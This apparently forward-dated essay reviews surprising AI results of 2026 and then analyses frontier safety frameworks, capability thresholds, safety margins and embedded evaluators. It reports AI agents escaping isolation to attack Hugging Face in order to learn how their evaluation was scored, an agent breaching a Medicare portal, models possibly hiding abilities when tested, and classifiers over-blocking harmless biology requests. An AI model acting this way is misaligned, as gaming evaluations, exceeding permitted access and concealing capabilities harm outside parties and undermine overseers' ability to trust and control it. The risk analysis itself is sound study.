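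The benefits so far are mostly to mathematics itself. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he is sure that some would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas. That understanding has begun with the quasi-Riemann proof, which experts have worked through. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that its implications are "staggering". Others saw a loss, including a group called the Association for Human Mathematics, which objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Aaronson finds that complaint absurd, though he wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

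### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased Claude model. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a simple estimate.

This time there were clear forecasts. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that days before the proof, the central estimate on Metaculus for a solution was 2035, and that a month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. An older Metaculus estimate, displayed beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021), was April 2044, with a range from June 2030 to February 2075. The proof came more than three years before the start of that range. In August, Scientific American had reported that the problem was no closer to being solved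 than a week before.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their predictions current, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better when asked about the chance of success within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". It later recognized that its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as a hint that the proof might already exist. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement ends on November 16, so he had known about the proof for at least four days.

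The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof's 17 million lines of code within a day. They confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran it through several independent checking programs. Two of those programs come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

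Mathematicians gained certainty, because many theorems that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" no longer need that condition, but they have gained much less understanding. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no readable version of the proof and that it would fill about 60,000 pages. Another mathematician, who had worked on the problem for over a decade, felt forced to release his own unfinished manuscript of fewer than 1,000 pages.

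The Association for Human Mathematics argues in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody can take responsibility for such a proof and that it concentrates scientific power in AI companies. The association also doubts that any mathematician could confirm the result with full certainty. The volunteers answered that objection the next day, but the worry about power does not depend on whether the proof is right.

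De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that gives people insight, which would exclude this one. That definition seems too strict, since a reader who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true now knows. But they are right that mathematicians still lack that insight.

### Fifty physics problems

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could devise with definite, unpublished answers. The final set had 50 problems, most of which a world expert could solve without AI in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and programming tools, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. One run of 50 problems is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 percent to nearly 100.

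Nobody outside the project could have forecast the score, because the problems were unpublished. The clearest surprise was that the answer key contained errors. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Rechecking answers marked wrong can only raise a score, but in each of these cases the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

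Physicists gain a cheap and accurate assistant for calculations, but beginners may lose some of their training, because supervisors used to assign problems like these as first research projects. Chandra and colleagues also note that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier one when the original proves too hard.

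### When an assumption turns out to be false

In July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, so the attack surprised its reviewers and designers. It effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which cryptographers usually measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is within reach of a large computing cluster.

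Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day. The scheme had been weak all along, and it was clearly better to learn this before anyone relied on it. The discovery protected people who would have used HAWK, though its designers lost years of work. But the search took only 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. An attacker with a similar model could look for flaws in schemes that people already use, and would have no reason to announce any they found.

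The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a list of conditions, each involving up to three of n true-or-false variables, and the task is to find out whether any assignment of the variables satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number c above zero, the worst-case work of any method grows at least as fast as 2^(cn). On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that this is false, meaning that there is a method for which the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month.

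Computer scientists had used the hypothesis, or a stronger version that its refutation also rules out, to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments are still logically valid, but they no longer support their conclusions because they start from a false assumption. The Riemann proof, by contrast, confirmed the theorems that had assumed its result. The refuted hypothesis was a forecast without a date or probability, but researchers had based a good deal of work on it.

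Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the result gave people seeking faster algorithms a new approach, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. It leaves open whether 3-SAT has a truly fast solution, and a better growth rate in theory may make no difference for puzzles of practical size. The result is unsettling mainly because modern cryptography also rests on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard. Those assumptions are different, but experts' confidence in them is now slightly weaker evidence that they are true.

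### Two break-ins

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July acted in a way researchers hadn't anticipated. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

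OpenAI's staff were surprised because they had relied on the isolation. People who had warned for years that capable agents would work around obstacles had less reason to be surprised. Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation, bore the direct harm, while other developers gained a warning from it.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program. The Australian government did not find out until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It is hard to identify anyone who gained. The public had no forecast to compare with the outcome, because few Australians would have thought to ask whether an American company's agent might enter a government health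 system.

### A harm that did not appear

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Many people had feared that AI would help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work.

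This result is a welcome surprise for anyone who expected a large effect, but a disappointing one for people who hoped AI would teach beginners laboratory skills. The result does not rule out a modest effect. In a trial of this size with two equal groups, if half of the unaided group could do a task, the AI group's success rate would need to be about 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be significant by the usual standard. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and the trial did not test whether AI helps people who already have training.

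### What a simple count leaves out

Of the eight cases, only the two break-ins were plainly unwelcome, and the other six were good or at least mixed. That split is very weak evidence of how AI's surprises have turned out overall, partly because it depends on what counts as one surprise. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The table compares them with the October mathematics release.

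| What counts as one good surprise | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each manuscript not withdrawn | 719 | 19 | 97% |
| Each problem | 372 | 19 | 95% |
| Each problem fully solved | 234 | 19 | 92% |
| The whole release | 1 | 19 | 5% |

None of these choices is obviously wrong, so someone who wants to show that AI's surprises are mostly good, or mostly bad, can find a way of counting that supports that conclusion.

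Timing distorts the count too, because companies tend to announce successes sooner than failures.

| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | By November 16 | November 20 |
| Core of Anthropic's 3-SAT method | October 16 | The same month |
| Hugging Face break-in | July | July |
| Medicare portal breach | June | September (the Australian government) |
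| Most of the 19 disclosed cases | May or June | By October 16 |

The Hugging Face case shows that bad news can also become public quickly, perhaps because the victim was an outside company. But delays matter more when AI use is growing quickly. If the total number of incidents doubles every four months and a company takes four months to disclose each one, the public will always be unaware of half of the incidents so far.

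Companies also choose which successes to show. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the success rate was the same 9 percent as in October, ten solutions would have taken about 108 attempts, and the cost per solution would be closer to $21,500. That is still very cheap for a problem that had seen no progress in a decade, but the model would be less reliable than the published solutions suggest.

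OpenAI did better in October by giving the total number of problems, 4,000. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that readers knew nothing about the failure rate or the procedure. The total gives a rough failure rate, but his complaint about the procedure is still reasonable, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Without the procedure, outsiders can't tell whether the ability extends beyond mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

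The physics test is better evidence in this respect. Chandra and colleagues fixed the set of problems, kept those that AI could solve and reported every result. But they got the problems from experts they knew and chose questions with checkable answers, which suit current AI well.

Some of the bias makes AI look bad. Journalists have reasons to prefer alarming stories, and few people write about an attack that never came. Millions of small, pleasant surprises, such as a model fixing a spreadsheet its user had given up on, are never recorded. The public record is therefore biased in both directions, and adding a few more bad cases isn't enough to correct it.

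### One ability behind good and bad results

A count also treats each surprise as unrelated to the others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in October that better coding had made AI better at both defending and attacking computer systems. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes these effects as "bound up, inseparably". The HAWK attack is an example, because the skill that protected the standard would also be useful to a thief.

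One surprise can also lead to another. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6. A welcome surprise at one company seems to have contributed to a larger one at another within six weeks, and dangerous abilities could build on each other in the same way.

Some people saw the Riemann proof as good in itself but a bad sign of what is coming. Häggström, a mathematician, fears it mainly because skill at mathematics has much in common with skill at AI research, and less because of its effect on his profession. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, similarly argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything a computer can test, including making better AI. He compares the announcement to news that a private company has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but shows that the production line works.

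One reply is that the hypothesis may have been easier to prove than people thought. Soares accepts this but answers that much more efficient ways to build AI may then also be easier to find than people think. The proof should therefore make people less sure that such methods are far away, but it doesn't show how close they are, because proving a theorem gives immediate, exact feedback, while testing a new training method can be slow and expensive.

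An accurate list would therefore give the Riemann proof two values, one for what it did for mathematics and one for how it changed the outlook for everything else. Adding them would be a mistake, because the second is a forecast of later surprises, and any that happen will have their own entries.

### Frequency against size

Even a perfect count would answer the wrong question. Imagine 100 surprises, of which 99 are worth +1 each to the people affected and one is worth −200. Ninety-nine percent of them are welcome, but their total value is

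99 × 1 − 200 = −101

so people would have been better off if every forecast had come true. More generally, surprises do more good than harm only if

share of good ones × average gain > share of bad ones × average loss

If 99 percent of surprises are good, the total is negative only when the average bad surprise is more than 99 times as large as the average good one.

The numbers are hard to assign. A proof that mathematicians can't yet read might be worth very little now and a great deal in ten years, and a patient and a minister value a secure health portal differently. Arguing openly about roughly how much each surprise matters is still better than giving a solved geometry problem and a breached government system equal weight.

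A long run of good results is also weaker evidence about the total than it seems. In the example, someone who saw the first 50 surprises, in random order, would have a 50 percent chance of seeing no disaster. If each surprise instead had an independent 1 percent chance of being a disaster, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be about 61 percent. In either case, many observers would see no disaster and conclude that surprises of this kind are always good.

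A few hundred successes, like those in the October release, can't rule out a risk of disaster large enough to outweigh the gains. If 372 independent surprises all turn out well, the chance of disaster on each could still plausibly be as high as 0.8 percent, because at that rate 372 in a row would go well about 5 percent of the time. If a disaster means a loss of 200, the expected loss is then 1.6 per surprise, more than the gain of 1. Ruling out a negative total with the same confidence would take about 600 successes in a row, or about 3 million if the possible loss were a million. The October results are weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, because they all came from one model and so were not independent, and because nobody had given the model a task in which a mistake could cause a disaster.

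### Losses that cannot be undone

Anyone who adds up gains and losses assumes that people can recover from the losses. They could recover from most of this year's. OpenAI withdrew the three faulty manuscripts, HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme, and OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But nobody can make a copied health record secret again or take back a published algorithm.

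Slow losses can also become hard to reverse. If physics departments stop training beginners on real calculations, in ten years they may have fewer experts who can tell when an AI is wrong, and training more would take another ten years.

The extreme case is a surprise that prevents all later ones, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. If people could expect 1,000 surprises worth +1 each, but each had a 1 percent chance of instead ending the series, they would collect only about 99 of those gains on average, before counting any direct harm. Cutting the chance tenfold, to 0.1 percent, would raise the average to about 630, more than six times as much.

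The more good someone expects from AI, the more reason they have to avoid a surprise that would permanently prevent it. Someone who thinks AI will cure most diseases has more to lose than someone who thinks it will only write better software.

Going slowly also causes irreversible harm. A patient who dies a year before a treatment arrives can't benefit from it. But a delay usually loses the gains of the years it lasts, while a permanent loss of control loses the gains of every year that would have followed. That comparison favors a limited delay, and only when the risk is substantial and the delay reduces it.

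### Why the rare cases remain unknown

None of the eight cases could plausibly have ended in a permanent loss of control, so they provide some indirect evidence but almost no direct evidence of how often more capable AI would cause one. For agents to cause permanent harm, they have to attempt something harmful, succeed, and do damage that people can't repair. The Hugging Face case is evidence mainly about the first step. More than half of the agents that METR described joined the attack. But the agents were in contact with one another, so this is closer to one observation than to 700.

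Suppose, for illustration, that agents attempt something dangerous in one of every 1,000 large projects, that 1 percent of attempts succeed, and that people cannot repair the damage in a tenth of those cases. Then one project in a million causes permanent harm. If more capable agents make dangerous attempts no more often but succeed half of the time, the risk becomes 50 times as high, and someone who tracked only the number of attempts would miss the increase.

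The same reasoning limits what pessimists can conclude from the break-ins. A model crossing a boundary to learn about its score does not prove that it would seize power if it could, and better training might make attempts much rarer before they become likely to succeed. A year with many proofs, a few break-ins and no catastrophe is much better evidence of how often small surprises happen than of how big the largest might be.

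### Keeping better records

A useful register of surprises would define what counts as one surprise before the year begins, so that nobody can choose the definition after seeing the results. It would also record the number of opportunities for surprises, because ten incidents in a million agent tasks are much more concerning than ten in a billion. For successes, developers would list every problem they gave the model, as OpenAI partly did in October.

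Each entry would need separate dates for when the event happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the developer told the people affected and the public. For the Medicare breach, those dates would show how much of the three-month gap passed before OpenAI knew. Entries for near misses should also include what prevented the harm. An attack that a safeguard stopped is more reassuring than one that failed because the agent made a mistake, since a better agent may not make the same mistake.

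Someone other than the developer should estimate how large and how reversible each gain or loss is, then repeat the estimate a year later. They could then test Aaronson's view that practical value will come later against what mathematicians did with the October results, and correct the first estimate of the harm from a breach if copied data had turned up somewhere.

Outside auditors could also estimate how many incidents are missing. They would search a random sample of agent activity without seeing the developer's list of incidents from that sample, then compare the two lists. Suppose the developer found 19 incidents and the auditors found 10, with five on both lists. The developer would have found half of the auditors' incidents, suggesting that it catches about half of all incidents and that the likely total is 19 × 10 ÷ 5 = 38. This assumes that every incident is equally easy to find,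 but both searches would tend to find the most obvious ones, so the true total would probably be higher.

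## Setting thresholds and safety margins before a jump

A register records past surprises. To limit the harm from the next one, a developer has to decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model approaches them. The leading developers set this out in their frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of these policies, including those of Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. The frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI.

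### From a named danger to a required safeguard

Under a framework, the developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and tests its models at intervals. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before taking further steps, such as releasing the model, using it inside the company or training it further.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. Anthropic is thinking of experts who number a few hundred worldwide, and of new weapons that could do at least as much damage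 as COVID-19.

The safeguards for CB-1 include security against model theft and classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework is still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

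The companies differ in how they time their checks and in what gives them a margin:

| Developer | When it checks | What provides a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report on all major risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or risky | Some safeguards that it applies before a model crosses the higher biology threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests, repeated over time | Safeguards before a critical level, and "tracked" levels in some areas since April 2026 |
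| OpenAI | Before it releases a frontier model, or when an agent substantially advances the frontier | A "High" level below the "Critical" one |

Anthropic also tests each new model before release. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. But the 30 days start when Anthropic decides this, which may be well after the model gained the ability.

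Early frameworks were more exact about when to test. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, and to keep a sixfold buffer. OpenAI planned to test after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind, in the first version of its framework in 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Such rules suit a period when most progress comes from bigger pretraining runs, but they are harder to apply when reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model whose pretraining loss has barely changed.

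The newer frameworks are more flexible, but an outsider can't tell from the table how much a model could improve between a warning and real danger. A developer can estimate this with a short calculation.

### What a margin has to cover

Suppose a model reaches the trigger level the day after a test. The developer won't notice until the next test, and will then need time to install safeguards. If development continues, the model's ability grows throughout that period. The margin has to cover this growth, plus the largest sudden jump that the developer wants to be prepared for:

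margin = growth rate × (time between tests + time to install safeguards) + largest jump allowed for

As an illustration, suppose the developer tests every three months and needs two months to install safeguards.

| Situation | Calculation | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2 points a month | 2 × (3 + 2) | 10 points |
| The same growth, plus a jump of 8 points | 2 × (3 + 2) + 8 | 18 points |
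| Growth doubles to 4 points a month | 4 × (3 + 2) + 8 | 28 points |

The last row assumes that faster research doesn't make jumps larger. At the original pace, an 8-point jump equaled four months of progress. If jumps still equal four months of progress after growth doubles, they rise to 16 points, and the developer needs a margin of 36.

With Anthropic's figures and the same test and installation times, the margin would be roughly 11 to 12 points on the company's index, more than twice the 5-point margin in the earlier example. Growth of 13.6 points a year adds 5.7 points over five months, and a jump as large as Mythos Preview's adds another 5.8. If progress has since doubled in speed, the margin rises to about 17 points. These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody knows what score on a general index would mean that a model can replace a weapons expert.

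A wide margin has a price, since safeguards start earlier and restrict people who mean no harm. At 4 points a month, a model that stays on trend takes seven months to cross a 28-point margin. If a test catches it right at the trigger level, the safeguards are in place two months later, which is five months before the model would become dangerous. The developer therefore has a reason to reduce the margin it needs:

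| Change, starting from 28 points | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| Test every month instead of every three months | 20 points |
| Prepare the safeguards in advance, so installation takes no time | 20 points |
| Do both | 12 points |
| Slow growth from 4 points a month to 2 | 18 points |

Slowing growth reduces the margin more than any other single change, but is the most expensive for a company with competitors. None of the changes removes the 8 points set aside for a jump. A developer may be able to reduce those 8 points by testing copies of the model saved during training, if the ability builds up gradually from one copy to the next.

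Testing more often is probably the cheapest option when a computer can run and score the tests. Cybersecurity is the best example. In August, after a few days of results, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, then unreleased. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. Early detection gave the company time to work on safeguards before it released the model in September.

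Biology tests are slower. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1, notes that this judgment depends on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for the higher threshold was an RNA design task from May. Running the human tests every month would require a steady supply of specialists, so preparing safeguards early is probably cheaper for biology.

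Early safeguards can still block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August because too many harmless requests were triggering them. The company kept its restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can disguise dangerous work as this kind of research.

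The August change also suggests a compromise, in which a developer builds strict classifiers, tests them thoroughly, and runs them on a looser setting until a warning arrives. Tightening them should then take much less time than building them, so the developer gets most of the benefit of a smaller margin while blocking less useful work in the meantime.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. It starts from Anthropic's decision to add protections against new types of weapons for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed CB-2. Developers already make decisions in this gray area, and outsiders could check those decisions more easily if the levels were set beforehand.

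### The judgment on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has had to make this decision repeatedly. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It was somewhat uncertain about its judgment on Mythos 5.1. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a more specific reason for the same conclusion, which was that the model had not improved on several weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

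Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9. For the biology assessment, Anthropic gave specialists a demanding research task and 16 hours to complete it with the model's help. One task involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Bacteriophage participants who said they could not have finished in time without the model | 13 of 16 |
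| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days |
| The same estimate for Opus 5.5 | 8.4 working days |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and doing calculations but had poor judgment. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated how new its ideas were, and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic therefore decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

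The feasibility scores support that decision, because a model that can't help specialists write a workable plan is a poor substitute for a world-leading expert. The time estimates are more worrying, as they rose by almost 80 percent in the seven weeks between the releases of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. However, they are hard to weigh, since graders had to guess how long work would have taken under conditions that nobody tested.

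Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement took the model over the threshold, but he wants to know what higher number would have crossed it. He also expects some future model to bring a step change, when someone finds a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance.

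His doubt is reasonable. If the remaining weaknesses keep a model below the threshold, the margin depends on how hard they are to remove, which a series of test scores doesn't measure. Poor judgment might improve slowly over five models, or a new training method might fix most of it at once. A feasibility score could stay low until the last serious weakness disappears, much as an all-or-nothing test can hide progress. The change might even come after release, if users found a better way to combine the model with other tools.

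Anthropic's best reply is that its safeguards don't depend on a model reaching the threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but the public can use only Fable, which has strong biology safeguards. Organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A mistaken judgment about CB-2 would therefore do less harm than if Anthropic had released the model without protection. It would still matter if someone stole the model, or if someone at an approved organization wanted to misuse it.

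Anthropic could answer Mowshowitz's question by publishing a trigger before it tests the next model. For example, it might promise to treat the model as CB-2 if any report scores at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility. Any number would be partly arbitrary, but the company would no longer choose the standard after seeing the result.

### A numerical threshold can be disputed too

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does include a number, but it has caused a sharper disagreement. A model can cross it in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, with much of the doubling plausibly due to automation. The new rate must also be twice the fastest that the company has sustained over at least three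 generations of models without significant help from AI.

In September, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Four days before Mythos 5.2 came out, METR published its estimate, which Mowshowitz summarizes as about 1.9 times the old rate and possibly as high as 3 times. He strongly disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the threshold still had not been crossed.

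METR's central estimate of 1.9 is too close to the threshold of 2 to settle whether it has been crossed. The threshold also leaves no margin. If progress at twice the old rate calls for much stronger safeguards, Anthropic needs to start preparing them well before progress reaches that rate. An earlier trigger, such as 1.5, would have been below METR's central estimate. Anthropic's policy already acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

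The decision also affects outside review. Anthropic must arrange a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. This requirement doesn't apply if the company decides that no model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review anyway.

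### What thresholds and tests miss

A framework's thresholds cover only the dangers its authors included. Anthropic's current table has four thresholds, which cover the two kinds of weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, although Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because of the model's skill at them.

That episode shows that a developer can act without a threshold, but it had to notice the ability first, and nothing in the table required it to respond. OpenAI has a cybersecurity threshold, but in 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) describes the change as no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion's dangers did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz was unconvinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework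 2.0*, he pointed out that the first version's "Critical" level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

A model that persuasive could do severe damage, so OpenAI's reason suits the weaker persuasion of 2025 better than it suits superintelligence. A framework could partly cover such cases by requiring a delay and a broader search for dangers after any large, unexpected gain in ability. Google DeepMind (2025) includes a systematic search for risks in its assessments. Such searches won't find everything, but they can find dangers that no existing threshold covers.

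Tests can also understate an ability that is on the list. The evaluators may use poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the model may recognize the test and hold back. Teams in the Mythos 5.2 biology tests reported significant practical problems that came from the surrounding software and not necessarily from the model, so someone with better software might get more out of the model. The assessment limitations listed in Anthropic's August Risk Report include the possibilities that a model has stronger hidden abilities and that it recognizes tests without being detected.

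Developers can respond by giving evaluators better tools and more time, and by testing versions of the model that have less safety training and so refuse fewer requests. METR found that seven of 12 policies address how to draw out a model's full ability. The margin has to cover any remaining error. If the tests might understate ability by 4 points, the 28-point margin in the illustration becomes 32 points.

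### Rules that companies can rewrite

A developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can change it. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the more demanding industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

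Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful company might leave the least careful ones to set the pace. This argument is serious, but every leading developer could use it at the same time. Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It may rarely have such evidence, and it concedes it will often have to use its judgment.

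Anthropic has published five versions of the policy in 2026, all within five months. The August Risk Report lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and for new types of weapons. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because Anthropic has learned a good deal about AI since 2023 and following an outdated test would not make anyone safer. The board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the differences. Anthropic could still weaken the policy under these rules, though it would be harder to do so secretly.

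Google DeepMind faces a similar criticism. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels and a stricter security standard, but finds the governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. All three companies could partly address this by applying a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. A company could then still revise a bad rule, but it couldn't loosen a rule to clear a model it was already training.

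### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can also check whether a company is applying its rules honestly. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

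Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove non-public information. METR may say that Anthropic has required redactions and whether its findings depend on them.

The first major test of these rules came three weeks later, with METR's report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could publish a table showing which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Redactions had mattered much less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

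The difference may come mainly from the subject, because evidence about faster research is more useful to competitors than evidence of misbehavior. Unfortunately, outsiders most need to check the evidence about research speed, since a developer needs a wider margin when the growth rate is higher.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

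In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that such arrangements could not work. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff, has no power that Anthropic cannot take away, and is too close to the company to be independent. An accountant with close enough ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

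Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority. It can't stop a release or insist on staying. Anthropic's policy bars people from conducting formal external reviews of its Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in the company or family, romantic or household ties to its employees. But ordinary friendships and the hope of being invited back are harder to rule out.

Even so, METR's November report led several prominent forecasters to change their dates, and it gave Mowshowitz a figure to compare with Anthropic's own judgment four days before a major release. METR needed access to the company to produce that figure, but readers who doubt it can't repeat the analysis without the redacted evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

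The timing of publication also matters. If ability is growing by 4 points a month and a developer delays an evaluator's report by two months, the model or its successor will have gained another 8 points by the time the public learns of a problem. That equals the largest jump the margin in the illustration allows for.

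## Slowing down and responding when a jump arrives

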